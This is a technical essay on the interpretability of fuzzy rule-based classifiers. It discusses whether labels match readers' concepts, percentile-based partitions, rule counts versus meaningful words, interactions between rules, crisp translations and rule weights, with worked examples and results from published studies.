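| Partition 1 | (34, 34, 35, 36) | (35, 36, 37, 38) | (37, 38, 42, 42) |
| Partition 2 | (34, 34, 35, 36) | (35, 36, 39.5, 40.5) | (39.5, 40.5, 42, 42) |

Two strong fuzzy partitions of body temperature can each have three labels, continuous sets in the right order, and 37 °C as fully Normal, yet classify a patient at 39 °C as fully High in the first and fully Normal in the second. A nurse who read "IF temperature is High" would expect the rule to cover this patient, but under the second partition it would not.

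The second partition lacks cointension. Zadeh calls two concepts cointensive if they refer to almost the same things. Alonso and colleagues regard cointension as the essence of interpretability, so the reader's concept of High and the model's fuzzy set High should cover nearly the same temperatures. They count a fuzzy system as comprehensible only if the meaning its sets and operators define agrees with the meaning a user infers from reading the rules.

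No condition on shape can guarantee that a fuzzy set matches its label. Suppose a partition meets the requirements, and every set μ(x) is replaced by μ(f(x)), where f is a continuous, strictly increasing function that maps the range onto itself, stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others. Every set stays normal, convex and continuous, the labels keep their number and order, and the degrees at each point still add up to 1. Coverage and the possibility measure also keep their values. Yet f can move the beginning of High almost anywhere. The similarity measure changes because it depends on areas, but it doesn't depend on where people would place the words. Only the requirement about special values uses information from outside the model, and it fixes only single points, which was not enough in the table.

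The same thing happens on a smaller scale in a real classifier, which Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez illustrate with a 27-year-old from a data set on income. The classifier uses a strong partition of age, with labels such as "very young", "young", "young adult" and "senior". It makes a 27-year-old "young" to degree 0.92 and "young adult" to degree 0.08. The two degrees add up to 1, as a strong partition requires. But most English speakers would call a 27-year-old a young adult, so they would misread any rule that uses that label.

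Showing cointension therefore requires evidence of how people use the words. *COLIBRI Fuzzy Model* (2025), a study of colour words, surveyed people about hue, saturation and intensity and plotted where on each scale the answers for a word fell. It gave the word a trapezoid if its core covered a range and a triangle if it peaked at one point, then searched for the partition that deviated least from the answers. The words are well-justified labels for the resulting sets, at least for people who see and name colours as the respondents did. Alonso and colleagues say that the words must be meaningful to the expected reader, which implies that a partition that is right for textile engineers can be wrong for their customers.

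### Low, Medium and High from percentiles

A designer with neither a survey nor an expert can derive the sets from the data. *Computing fuzzy partitions*, by the developers of the fuzzy-classifier library Ex-Fuzzy, describes quantiles as one of the most typical ways to do this. A quantile, or percentile, is the value below which a given share of the training cases lies. The paper explains that the developers use three labels because Low, Medium and High are easy to understand.

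In their classifier trained by gradient descent, Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues print such a partition. With Q₀ to Q₅ for the values at the percentiles 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, the trapezoids are

- Low: (Q₀, Q₀, Q₁, Q₂)
- Medium: (Q₁, (Q₁ + Q₂)/2, (Q₂ + Q₃)/2, Q₃)
- High: (Q₂, Q₃, Q₄, Q₄)

Let t run from 0 at Q₁ to 1 at Q₂. The degree of Low falls as 1 − t, while the degree of Medium rises as 2t until it reaches 1 halfway. Low is still 0.5 there, so the degrees add up to 1.5 and the partition is not strong. The same happens with Medium and High halfway between Q₂ and Q₃. Low and Medium cross at t = 1/3, where both have degree 2/3. In a strong partition they would cross at degree 1/2. The trapezoids in the three-rule classifier of Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues are built the same way, which is why X1 = 3 could be almost fully Medium and still half Low.

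In Bodenhofer and Bauer's terms, the order is intact, but "Low and at least Medium", which should be empty, has degree 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 at the halfway point. A reader who takes Low and Medium as alternatives won't expect a value to be completely Medium and also half Low.

The upper end is worse. High ends with a vertical drop at Q₄, the 80th percentile, and with the sets as printed, no label covers the highest fifth of the training cases. A rule about High income would therefore not apply to the people with the highest incomes.

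This is very probably a misprint in the list of percentiles. The trapezoids use only Q₀ to Q₄, so the printed Q₅ is never used. *Source code for ex_fuzzy.utils*, from the lead author's library Ex-Fuzzy, contains a function with exactly these trapezoids but only five percentiles (0, 20, 50, 80 and 100), so Q₄ is the maximum and High covers the top of the range. The library's default function uses the article's six percentiles, but with different trapezoids: Low (Q₀, Q₀, Q₁, Q₂), Medium (Q₁, Q₂, Q₃, Q₄) and High (Q₃, Q₄, Q₅, Q₅). The article seems to combine the trapezoids of one function with the percentiles of the other, and the paper on the fuzzy tree learner reprints the combination. Ex-Fuzzy is a general library, not the classifier's own program, so its code doesn't show which version the experiments used. The sum of 1.5 is not a misprint, because it also occurs in the library's five-percentile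 version.

*Reliable Classification with Conformal Learning and Interval-Type 2 Fuzzy Sets* (2025) uses another variant, in which Low falls from the 20th percentile to the median, Medium peaks at the median, and High rises from the median to the 80th percentile. If Medium is a triangle, the three membership degrees add up to 1. For a feature whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the four versions give these degrees.

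| Version | x = 30 | x = 50 | x = 70 | x = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | Low 0.5, Medium 1 | Medium 1, High 0.5 | High 1 | no label |
| Same trapezoids, five percentiles | Low 0.67, Medium 0.67 | Medium 1 | Medium 0.67, High 0.67 | High 1 |
| Ex-Fuzzy default | Low 0.5, Medium 0.5 | Medium 1 | Medium 0.5, High 0.5 | High 1 |
| Medium peaks at the median | Low 0.67, Medium 0.33 | Medium 1 | Medium 0.33, High 0.67 | High 1 |

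The value 30 is mainly Medium in the first row, undecided in the next two and mainly Low in the last.

The default trapezoids form a strong partition as long as the percentiles are distinct, and Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez start from the same trapezoids when they use three labels. The labels' meanings still depend on the training sample. A value is fully High if it is among the highest fifth of the training cases. If a dye works ran its baths cool for a year, the 80th percentile might be 108 °C, and a bath at 110 °C would count as fully High, although the engineer's High only begins at 115 °C. Retraining on another year's data could shift every label.

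Pota and Esposito object on principle to requiring that each label cover an equal share of the cases. The requirement roughly amounts to assuming that short, medium and tall people are equally numerous, which may be untrue and doesn't make the words any clearer. On the other hand, quantiles ensure that each label has enough training cases to learn from, and "high for our patients" is a good concept for a doctor who knows that this is what the label means. But the printed rule contains only the word "High", so the doctor also needs the percentiles and a description of the sample.

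The default trapezoids are sound on an evenly spread feature, but they can fail the requirement of distinguishability on a skewed one. Suppose a feature counts how often a rare word occurs in an email, and 85% of the emails don't contain it. The 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles are then all 0, so the trapezoid formula gives vertical sides. An email without the word is fully Low, fully Medium and fully High, and any email with the word is fully High, even if the word occurs only once.

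Designers can avoid most of this by supplying the sets themselves. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues' classifier lets the user control the partitions, so the dye works could replace the percentiles with the engineer's trapezoids. High would then still begin at 115 °C when the next year's data arrived.

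## Few rules versus meaningful words

With the engineer's trapezoids, "High" means what the staff of the dye works expect, but the list of rules is no shorter than before. An algorithm that deletes rules until five remain shortens the list without making any word clearer. Researchers describe both changes as gains in interpretability, although a rule base can have either one without the other.

### Counting and meaning

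Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2011), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, sort the interpretability measures in the literature into four groups, according to whether they assess complexity or semantics and whether they apply to the rule base or the fuzzy partitions. Complexity measures concern how much there is to read, and semantic measures concern whether the words keep their meaning.

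| | Rule base | Fuzzy partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | number of rules, number of conditions | number of fuzzy sets, number of features |
| Semantics | consistency, number of rules that fire at the same time, transparent rule structure, cointension | coverage, normality, distinguishability, degrees that add up to about 1, closeness to sets the user already accepts |

Sparsity belongs to the upper row and linguistic interpretability to the lower one. A rule base is consistent if rules with similar conditions have similar conclusions. Gacto and colleagues use "cointension" in a slightly different sense, to mean that the model's inputs and outputs relate to each other much as they do in the system being modeled. This is closer to accuracy than to a match between a reader's concept and a fuzzy set.

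Most researchers use the counts in the upper row. Gacto and colleagues surveyed work from 1995 to 2010 and found that most of it relied on such counts, very often the number of rules. They prefer the total number of conditions, which reflects both the number and the length of the rules. Alonso and colleagues also find that most published indexes only count the parts of a model. They call the two qualities readability and comprehensibility, and link readability to the limits of short-term memory. They think counts are popular because they are simple and objective, while measures of meaning are partly subjective and hard to formalise.

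No semantic measure is generally accepted. In *Comparison and Design of Interpretable Linguistic vs. Scatter FRBSs*, Galende, Gacto and colleagues (2014) knew of no semantic measure that accounted for the operators for "and" and for the final decision, although these affect how the rules interact. *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases* (Pontoizeau, Caillière and colleagues, 2025) presents FuzzIC, a tool that computes several complementary criteria for the same rule base.

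Counts are also easy to optimise automatically. Ishibuchi and Nojima (2007), in *Analysis of Interpretability-Accuracy Tradeoff of Fuzzy Systems*, use an evolutionary algorithm with three goals: many correctly classified training cases, few rules, and few conditions in total. It returns a range of rule bases, none of which is better than another on one goal without being worse on a different one. For each feature, the algorithm can choose among fourteen fuzzy sets from four partitions with two, three, four and five labels. Each partition has its own Small. If the sets are evenly spaced triangles on a scale from 0 to 1, the value 0.3 is Small to degree 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 or 0, depending on the partition. Ishibuchi and Nojima mark the difference with superscripts, but the choice of Small doesn't change the number of rules or conditions, so the goals don't favour using the same one throughout.

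*FRULER* (Rodríguez-Fdez, Mucientes and Bugarín, 2015) distinguishes linguistic rule bases, whose rules all share one partition per feature, from "approximative" ones, in which every rule has its own fuzzy sets. Two approximative rules about High temperature may therefore refer to different temperatures. Counting the rules and conditions doesn't reveal this, although counting the fuzzy sets does. Approximative rule bases are usually more accurate, so a designer who considers only accuracy and the number of rules will tend to choose them.

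### One decision, four rule bases

According to Bodenhofer and Bauer, a fuzzy system is interpretable if a person can estimate its behaviour by reading and understanding the rule base alone. This gives a practical test for comparing a rule base with few rules to one with meaningful labels.

Suppose that the dye works wants to identify faulty batches. Temperature has the engineer's sets, in which High rises from 0 at 115 °C to 1 at 125 °C. Concentration runs from 0 to 5%, with Low at (0, 0, 1, 2), Medium at (1, 2, 3, 4) and High at (3, 4, 5, 5). "And" means the minimum, and the winning rule decides. A short list with sound labels could be

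- IF temperature is High and concentration is High THEN Faulty
- IF temperature is at most Medium THEN Acceptable
- IF concentration is at most Medium THEN Acceptable

A short list with misleading labels has the same three rules, word for word, but its temperature sets come from a year when the works ran its baths cool. Medium is therefore (95, 100, 103, 108) and High is (103, 108, 140, 140).

A long list with sound labels uses the engineer's sets and also includes dyeing time and acidity, each with three labels. It has one rule for each of the 81 combinations of labels. The nine rules that combine High temperature with High concentration have the conclusion Faulty, and the other 72 have Acceptable.

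Finally, a crisp rule does without labels: IF temperature is above 120 °C and concentration is above 3.5% THEN Faulty, otherwise Acceptable.

For example, a textile engineer might have a batch at 112 °C with a concentration of 4.5% and see the rules but not the fuzzy sets.

| Rule base | Rules | Conditions | Engineer expects | Model returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, sound labels | 3 | 4 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
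| Short, misleading labels | 3 | 4 | Acceptable | Faulty |
| Long, sound labels | 81 | 324 | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Crisp thresholds | 1 | 2 | Acceptable | Acceptable |

The short sound list, the long list and the crisp rule classify every batch alike, except for ties exactly on the boundary. In the short list, the rule for Faulty fires at the smaller of the two degrees of High, and the stronger rule for Acceptable fires at 1 minus that number, so Faulty wins when both degrees exceed 0.5. This happens above 120 °C and above 3.5%. In the long list, the strongest rule is the one with the best-fitting label for each feature, which gives the same boundaries.

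Yet the three are useful for different things. From the short sound list, the engineer sees immediately that only heat and concentration matter, and can predict most batches. Close to 120 °C the words are not enough to predict the outcome, but the strengths show how close the decision is. For example, a concentrated batch at 121 °C is Faulty by 0.6 to 0.4. With the long list, the engineer can predict any batch correctly by looking it up, but has to compare dozens of rules to discover that time and acidity never change the outcome. Anyone with a thermometer can apply the crisp rule exactly, because "120 °C" is unambiguous. But a newcomer can't tell from it whether 120 °C is unusually hot for this process, or that a batch at 121 °C was a close call.

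The short list with misleading labels is as easy to read as the short list with meaningful ones, but the engineer will misunderstand what the model predicts for every highly concentrated batch between 105.5 and 120 °C. If defects really begin at about 106 °C, this model is the most accurate of the four, yet an engineer who followed its rules as written would keep running concentrated baths at 112 °C.

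Counting ranks the crisp rule first, the long list last, and the two short lists equally. In *Complexity, interpretability and explanation capability of fuzzy rule-based classifiers*, Ishibuchi, Kaisho and Nojima (2009) similarly found that the least complex rule base was not always the most interpretable, using very simple artificial classification problems. They also distinguish a rule base that people can understand as a whole from one that can explain a single result. The long list in the dye works explains each result with one complete description of the batch, though few people would take in all 81 rules. In a companion paper, *Discussions on Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems using Simple Examples*, Ishibuchi and Nojima (2009) add that the choice between such rule bases should depend partly on the user's preference.

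Preferences differ partly because readers have different prior knowledge. Furuhashi (2002), in *On Interpretability of Fuzzy Models*, found that conciseness helps a reader who knows nothing about the system, but that the most concise model may not be the most interpretable for someone with prior knowledge. The misleading list would probably surprise the experienced engineer more than a newcomer to the dye works, who has no existing idea of what High temperature means for the label to contradict.

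### Deleting rules and dropping conditions

The two goals also conflict. Alonso and colleagues ask that a rule base be complete, meaning that at least one rule fires above a threshold, usually 0.5, for every possible case. Without such a rule, nobody can justify the decision by pointing to a rule that fits.

In a strong partition, every value belongs to some label to degree 0.5 or more. If the rule base has a rule for every combination of labels, one of the rules names exactly these best-fitting labels. With n features, its firing strength is at least

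- 0.5 under the minimum
- 0.5ⁿ under the product

With the product, the strongest rule is guaranteed a strength of only 0.25 for two features and about 0.03 for five. The worst case occurs when every measurement lies where two labels cross. With five features, 32 rules then fire at about 0.03 each. The low strengths are less of a concern because, under the product, the strengths of all the rules in a complete grid add up to 1. But no single rule describes the case well, so a reader can't find one reason for the decision.

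Even this guarantee requires a long list of rules. In *Interpretability and Complexity of Design in the Creation of Fuzzy Logic Systems*, Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues (2019) report that telling three species of iris apart by four measurements takes 16 rules with two labels per measurement and 81 with three. They reduce the 81 rules to 27 by splitting the system into smaller ones that feed into each other, but the labels on the intermediate results no longer describe anything a botanist could measure on a flower.

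Deleting rules from the grid leaves some inputs uncovered. If the partitions are strong and the rule for (High, High, Low) is missing, a case that is fully High, High and Low fires no rule. In Ishibuchi and Nojima's experiments, the classifier rejects such a case.

Designers usually shorten rules as well as deleting them, since a rule without a condition on time covers all dyeing times. Short rules also avoid the very low strengths that the product gives to long ones. But general rules overlap with specific ones, and the overlap can change the output. Ishibuchi, Yamamoto and Nakashima (2006), in *An Approach to Fuzzy Default Reasoning for Function Approximation*, compress a table of 25 rules, each with two conditions, into three:

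- y is small
- IF x₁ is small THEN y is medium
- IF x₁ is small and x₂ is small THEN y is large

People read these rules as a general statement with exceptions, like "birds fly, but penguins don't", and conclude that y is large when both inputs are small. But in the usual calculation, all three rules fire at 1 when both inputs are 0, and the average of small (0), medium (0.5) and large (1) is 0.5, or medium. Ishibuchi and colleagues solve this by multiplying the weight of a general rule by 1 minus the firing strength of each more specific rule inside it. When both inputs are 0, the two general rules then drop out and y becomes large, as people expect. However, a rule's weight now depends on the inputs and on the other rules, which a reader can't see in the rule itself.

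Holes occur in published rule bases too. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues print six rules for the diabetes data. A patient is not diabetic

- if diabetes pedigree is Low and age is Low,
- if skin thickness is Low and insulin is Medium,
- if body mass index is Low,
- if blood pressure is High and insulin is Low, or
- if the number of pregnancies is Medium, blood pressure is High and age is Medium,

and is diabetic if glucose is High. With six rules and eleven conditions, the list does very well on any count. But take a patient whose glucose and blood pressure are fully Low, and whose age, body mass index and skin thickness are fully High. Each of the six rules requires one of these five features to be at the opposite end of its scale, so none of them fires, and both classes score 0. Accuracy doesn't give this away either, since classifiers of this type got 73.25% of the diabetes cases right,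 slightly more than an ordinary decision tree with 71.95%.

A designer can at least choose which input combinations no rule covers. *Interpretable fuzzy systems for forward osmosis desalination* (2025) describes a method in which experts define clearly distinguishable fuzzy sets and the designer prunes rules by their firing strength, presumably starting with those that fire least on the data. The resulting model predicted about as well as one with fuzzy sets derived from clusters in the data.

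### What the words and the short list cost in accuracy

Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues measured both accuracy and size on what they describe as 40 data sets, though they list 39. They trained each method on four fifths of the cases, tested it on the rest, and repeated this five times. Their compact fuzzy classifier had three labels per numerical feature, at most 15 rules and at most three conditions per rule.

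| Method | Accuracy (%) | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules from a genetic algorithm | 70.46 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| Compact fuzzy classifier, winning rule | 76.90 | 13.8 | 1.9 |
| Larger version, additive voting | 78.00 | 50.0 | 1.9 |
| C4.5 decision tree | 76.87 | 131.9 | 8.1 |
| CART decision tree | 80.67 | 39.8 | 5.8 |
| Neural network on the measurements | 82.84 | | |
| Neural network on the label memberships | 83.32 | | |
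| Random forest | 85.87 | | |

The row for additive voting uses the figures from the paper's appendix. The main comparison lists 78.00% with 32.3 rules of 1.3 conditions, but the appendix gives 77.36% for that smaller version.

CART, which splits the data at crisp thresholds, was 3.8 percentage points more accurate than the compact fuzzy classifier but used roughly 229 conditions in total, compared with 27. Someone who has to read the whole model may have good reason to accept the fuzzy classifier's lower accuracy. The random forest, a vote among at least a hundred trees, was another five points more accurate but was not readable at all. Although C4.5 had by far the longest list of rules, it was no more accurate than the compact classifier.

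Of the two neural networks, one received the original measurements and the other received only their degrees of Low, Medium and High. They performed almost equally well, so on average the three labels reduced accuracy very little. This is hard to reconcile with the main text of the paper, in which Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues say they believe that the fuzzy sets limited all the fuzzy classifiers. The compact classifier uses the same degrees as the second network but scores 6.4 points lower. Most of the loss therefore arises in the step from degrees to a few short rules.

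The compact classifier trails the network that received the label memberships by an average of 3.9 points on the 25 data sets with two classes and 11.5 points on the 14 with three or more. The largest gap is on a collection of 101 animals in seven classes, where the network scored 95.24% and the compact classifier 60.95%. With fifteen rules for seven classes, the compact classifier has only about two rules per class to describe groups such as mammals, birds and insects.

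Some of this loss may be due to the training, though. When Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues let the genetic algorithm use 30 rules per class instead of five, with three labels and three conditions, accuracy fell from 70.67% to 62.14%. Thirty rules can express everything that five can, so the larger rule bases either overfitted the training cases or, as they conclude, the algorithm couldn't find good ones. Their additive version also did slightly worse when its limit rose from 70 rules to 100. A better search might find small rule bases that are more accurate than the ones these algorithms found.

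The experiment also does not show that three words are enough. The network received degrees such as 0.37, which on the sloping part of a fuzzy set identify the measurement exactly. Different measurements become indistinguishable only on the flat parts. Averages also hide exceptions. On the two-feature "banana" data set, the network with label memberships reached 81.53% and CART 89.04%, and on thyroid data they reached 92.86% and 99.39%. Well-placed thresholds seem to matter on these data sets, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

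The fuzzy sets in this comparison came from percentiles, so they adapted to each data set. That probably helped limit the loss of accuracy from using the vocabulary. If the dye works insisted on the engineer's trapezoids, the words would be reliable, but the loss of accuracy could be larger than in these experiments, particularly if most batches fell under a single label.

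## What the rules do together

A short list of rules with sound labels is not enough for a reader to tell which rule will win. The three-rule classifier from the earlier example chooses class 0 if X1 is Low, class 1 if X2 is High and class 2 if X1 is High. It puts a case with X1 = 4.9 and X2 = 1 in class 0, and a case with X1 = 5.0 and X2 = 1 in class 2. In both cases X1 and X2 are Medium to degree 1, so anyone using the model's labels would describe the two identically.

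When X1 is 4.9, it is also Low to degree 0.016, and when it is 5.0, it is High to degree 0.009. X2 is not High in either case, so only one rule fires each time, and that rule determines the result. No rule mentions Medium, so X1's full membership in Medium has no effect. Between X1 = 3.04 and X1 = 7.09, where X1 is fully Medium, the two rules about X1 never fire above 0.5, but they determine the result whenever X2 is 1.19 or less.

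In this classifier, the rule "IF X1 is Low THEN class 0" also determines the class of cases in which X1 is hardly Low, if the other rules fit even less. Its effect therefore depends on the rest of the list, although people tend to read it as a statement about cases with a low X1.

### Comparing degrees of different features

Co-firing makes this dependence stronger. If X1 is below 4.96 and X2 is above 1.19, the rules for class 0 and class 1 both fire, and the classifier compares how Low X1 is with how High X2 is. On the slopes of the two fuzzy sets, class 0 wins if

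(4.96 − X1)/3.84 > (X2 − 1.19)/2.69

which is the same as X1 < 4.96 − 1.43 × (X2 − 1.19). Each additional unit of X2 thus lowers the boundary by 1.43 units of X1. This exchange rate appears in none of the rules. It is the ratio of the widths of the two slopes, 3.84/2.69, so a designer who widened the slope of High to make the label more gradual would also change the exchange rate, perhaps without noticing.

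The comparison assumes that 0.6 Low on one feature counts as much as 0.6 High on another. A strong partition connects the degrees of neighbouring labels within one feature, since they add up to 1, but nothing connects the degrees of temperature with those of acidity.

Rules for different classes can tie even when each input fully matches a label. If X1 is at most 1.12 and X2 is at least 3.88, X1 is fully Low and X2 is fully High, so the rules for class 0 and class 1 both fire at strength 1. A reader couldn't choose between the classes from the rules, but a program normally returns one anyway.

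Rules that share a condition interact in another way. Suppose the dye works has only these two rules:

- IF temperature is High and concentration is High THEN Faulty
- IF temperature is High and concentration is Medium THEN Acceptable

Klose (2004) proves in *Partially Supervised Learning of Fuzzy Classification Rules* that a feature cannot reverse the order of two rules that use the same fuzzy set for it. A change in temperature strengthens or weakens both rules together, so the weaker rule can tie with the stronger one but not overtake it. Under the minimum, ties can cover whole areas. With the engineer's fuzzy sets, a bath at 118 °C and 3.3% has a temperature that is High to degree 0.3 and a concentration that is Medium to degree 0.7 and High to degree 0.3. Both rules fire at 0.3, although the concentration fits Medium much better. At this concentration, the rules tie for every bath above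 115 °C and up to 118 °C. The product gives 0.21 for Acceptable and 0.09 for Faulty, as a reader would expect.

Rules about Medium temperature would settle this case because they would fire more strongly. But Klose shows that when the minimum is used to combine a rule's conditions, there can be areas where rules tie if the fuzzy sets are unevenly spaced, even if every combination of labels has a rule. Klose therefore prefers the product.

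A Mamdani system gives no precedence to more specific rules, so an exception may have no effect. Suppose one rule says that a batch is Faulty if temperature is High, and another says that it is Acceptable if temperature is High and concentration is Low. The extra condition can lower the second rule's firing strength but never raise it. If the rules are unweighted and the strongest-firing rule alone determines the output, the exception can at best tie with the general rule.

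### Crisp rules with the same decisions

A fuzzy classifier outputs a definite class, whatever the membership degrees. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues therefore translate the classifier into crisp rules that make exactly the same decisions. Their method applies when the rules are unweighted and a single winning rule determines the class.

Each fuzzy rule fires above zero inside a box. On the features that the rule mentions, the box extends as far as the fuzzy sets do, and on the others it covers the whole range. The boxes overlap, and the overlaps divide the space of possible cases into regions. In each region a particular set of rules fires and no others do. The algorithm works through these sets by size:

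1. For each single rule, it looks for the region where that rule fires alone. If there is one, it writes a crisp rule that assigns the region to the rule's class.
2. For each pair of rules whose boxes overlap, it looks for the region where only these two fire. If there is one, it writes one crisp rule for each member of the pair: IF the case lies in this region and this fuzzy rule fires at least as strongly as any rule for another class, THEN the class is this rule's class.
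3. It does the same for sets of three, four and more rules, until no set of the next size can fire together.

If two rules can never fire together, the algorithm skips every larger set of rules that contains both. In the first step, the printed pseudo-code uses a rule's whole box instead of the part where the rule fires alone. This is evidently a mistake, because the paper's worked example uses only that part, and using the whole box would make the crisp rules contradict each other.

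The three-rule classifier has four regions and six crisp rules. In the table, Low(X1) is the degree to which X1 is Low, and so on.

| X1 | X2 | Further condition | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 4.96 | up to 1.19 | none | 0 |
| below 4.96 | above 1.19 | Low(X1) ≥ High(X2) | 0 |
| below 4.96 | above 1.19 | Low(X1) ≤ High(X2) | 1 |
| above 4.96 | above 1.19 | High(X1) ≤ High(X2) | 1 |
| above 4.96 | above 1.19 | High(X1) ≥ High(X2) | 2 |
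| above 4.96 | up to 1.19 | none | 2 |

The translation makes explicit the boundary at 4.96 and the comparisons between features, which are only implicit in the fuzzy rules. Four of the six rules still compare membership degrees, so their boundaries are slanted rather than plain thresholds. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues also trained a decision tree with at most six leaves on the same data. A tree's boundaries are always parallel to the axes, and this one needed three separate boxes for class 1.

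For N fuzzy rules, the number of crisp rules is at most N × 2^(N−1). Each of the other N − 1 rules either fires along with a given rule or doesn't, which makes 2^(N−1) possible combinations, and the given rule contributes one crisp rule to each. The limit is 12 for three fuzzy rules, 5,120 for ten and more than ten million for twenty.

Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues applied the method to rule bases that a genetic algorithm had learned from five public data sets. The rule bases had three or five labels per feature and at most 10 or 20 rules. The table gives six of the twenty results. "Share of limit" is the number of crisp rules divided by N × 2^(N−1).

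| Data set | Labels | Fuzzy rules | Crisp rules | Share of limit | Crisp rules on boxes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.13 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Iris | 3 | 5 | 16 | 0.20 | 121 | 0.98 |
| Australian | 3 | 5 | 63 | 0.79 | 1,399 | 0.82 |
| Australian | 3 | 7 | 45 | 0.10 | 1,828 | 0.80 |
| Magic | 3 | 6 | 143 | 0.74 | 2,197 | 0.81 |
| Vehicle | 3 | 8 | 686 | 0.67 | 104,102 | 0.44 |

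One rule base with five rules has 16 crisp equivalents and another with five rules has 63, although a reader who only counted rules would consider them equally simple. On the Australian data, the rule base with seven rules has fewer crisp equivalents than the one with five.

Dividing the number of crisp rules by the number of fuzzy rules gives the average number of combinations of rules in which a rule fires. This is about 3 out of a possible 16 for iris with five rules, and about 13 for the five Australian rules. In the vehicle rule base, which has eight rules, a rule fires in 86 combinations on average, out of a possible 128. To know what one of these rules does, a reader would have to consider every combination in which it fires.

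The column "Crisp rules on boxes" gives the number of crisp rules when each must apply to a box. The regions are often not boxes, because removing one box from another can leave an L shape, which the method must cut into boxes. In the 18 dimensions of the vehicle data, this produces 104,102 rules. These rules still require comparing firing strengths wherever rules for different classes fire together.

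### What the number of crisp rules measures

Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues propose measuring a rule base's complexity by the number of crisp rules, with fewer rules meaning that it is easier to interpret. This measure can rate a readable rule base as complex. Suppose the dye works tests each batch for ten impurities, using ten rules of the form "IF impurity k is High THEN Faulty", and accepts a batch if no rule fires. It is easy to see that a batch is Faulty as soon as one impurity is High to any degree. But any combination of the ten rules can fire together, so the algorithm reaches its limit of 5,120 crisp rules, all with the class Faulty. Ten thresholds would classify every batch the same way, but the algorithm doesn't find them because it never merges neighbouring regions that have the same class.

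In this example, the large number of equivalent crisp rules reflects how compactly the fuzzy rules describe the decisions, not any obscurity in the rule base. On real data, one can tell compactness from obscurity by checking how many rules a crisp method needs for the same accuracy. On the magic data, six fuzzy rules, equivalent to 143 crisp ones, reached an accuracy of 0.81. A decision tree needed 1,336 rules to match that, which makes the fuzzy rule base look compact. But RIPPER-k, an algorithm that learns crisp rules directly, reached 0.85 with 27 rules. On the vehicle data, RIPPER-k reached 0.68 with 16 rules, while eight fuzzy rules reached only 0.44, so the fuzzy classifier's complicated boundaries did not make it more accurate there.

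A low count doesn't prove that the rules are clear either, because it depends only on which boxes overlap. If a designer stretches the temperature scale so that High begins at a different point, the overlaps and the count stay the same. Fernandez-Peralta and colleagues see this independence from the partitions as an advantage, because it allows comparisons between classifiers with different fuzzy sets. But it also means that a rule base can have a low count even if its partition classes a patient at 39 °C as Normal.

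### Rule weights

A rule weight can give an exception the effect that its author intended. Suppose the general rule "IF temperature is High THEN Faulty" has a weight of 0.6, and its exception, with the additional condition that concentration is Low, has a weight of 0.9. Under the product, the exception wins if

0.9 × High(temperature) × Low(concentration) > 0.6 × High(temperature)

and therefore whenever concentration is Low to a degree above 0.67. The label "Low" then does roughly what a reader expects.

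Critics object that the weights change what the labels mean. When a rule multiplies its membership degrees, w × μ₁ × μ₂ equals (w × μ₁) × μ₂, so a weight has the same effect as a fuzzy set whose peak is w instead of 1. In the dye works, "High temperature" would in effect peak at 0.6 in one rule and at 0.9 in the other. Klose traces this argument to Nauck and Kruse (1998). In *Adaptive Rule Weights in Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2000), Nauck recommends that learning algorithms change the fuzzy sets directly instead of using weights.

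Ishibuchi and Nakashima draw the opposite conclusion from the same equivalence. According to Klose, they argue that adjusting the fuzzy sets separates the labels from their meanings, so it is better to adjust the weights instead. Their 2001 paper, *Effect of rule weights in fuzzy rule-based classification systems*, examines classifiers in which each rule has a certainty grade and a single winning rule decides the class.

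Klose finds the two positions contradictory and thinks neither is simply right. The equivalence holds in only one direction, because any positive weight can be turned into a change of the fuzzy sets, but few such changes can be turned into a weight. No weight can make High temperature start at 125 °C instead of 115 °C. If a rule about Medium temperature has weight w_M and one about High temperature has weight w_H, then with the engineer's sets the boundary between them lies where High has the degree w_M/(w_M + w_H). Equal weights put it at 120 °C, and weights of 1 for Medium and 0.5 for High put it at 121.7 °C. No positive weights can move it outside the range from 115 to 125 °C, where the two labels overlap. A reader can also see a printed weight but not a shift in a fuzzy set. For both reasons, weights seem less harmful than shifted sets.

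The effect of rule weights can be hard to foresee. Klose illustrates this with nine rules that cover all combinations of three labels on two features. When the minimum was used to combine the conditions in each rule, lowering three of the weights from 1.0 to 0.985 was enough to switch whole areas of ties to the other class. Weights as far apart as 0.4 and 1.0 moved the remaining boundaries only slightly.

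Weights matter more when the rules are few and general. *Interpreting Contrastive Embeddings in Specific Domains with Fuzzy Rules* (Fumanal-Idocin, Jamalifard and Andreu-Perez, 2024) uses rules to sort stroke patients' comments about their exercises into groups, based on how positive, negative or subjective the comments are. The winning rule has the highest product of firing strength and a weight called the "dominance score". In one of the rule bases, a rule for group 2 has a dominance score of 0.54 and the only rule for group 3 has 0.04. If both fire, the group 2 rule wins with a firing strength of 0.08, even when the group 3 rule matches perfectly.

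The dominance score is the rule's average firing strength on the training cases of its class, multiplied by its share of all the rules' total firing strength on those cases. Adding a rule can therefore change the weights of the existing ones. The paper prints the scores next to the rules, so a reader can at least take them into account.

Weights can also have an exact probabilistic meaning. A naive Bayes classifier multiplies the frequency of a class by the probability density of each measurement within that class. Klose proves that it is equivalent to a fuzzy classifier with one rule per class and the product as "and". Each fuzzy set is a density divided by its peak, and the rule weight is the class frequency multiplied by all the peaks. If two classes are equally frequent but one is spread twice as widely over a single feature, its density there is half as high, so its rule has half the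 weight even though it is no less reliable. A reader therefore needs to know how the designer calculated a weight to interpret it.

### Weights missing from the printed rules

The classifier that Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues trained by gradient descent has weights that do not appear in the text of its rules. For every rule, the training adjusts a number for each label of each feature and further numbers that determine which features the rule uses. A softmax function turns the competing numbers into shares that add up to 1, and the rule takes the label or feature with the largest share. The rule's strength is then

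s = product over its conditions of (feature share × label share × membership degree)

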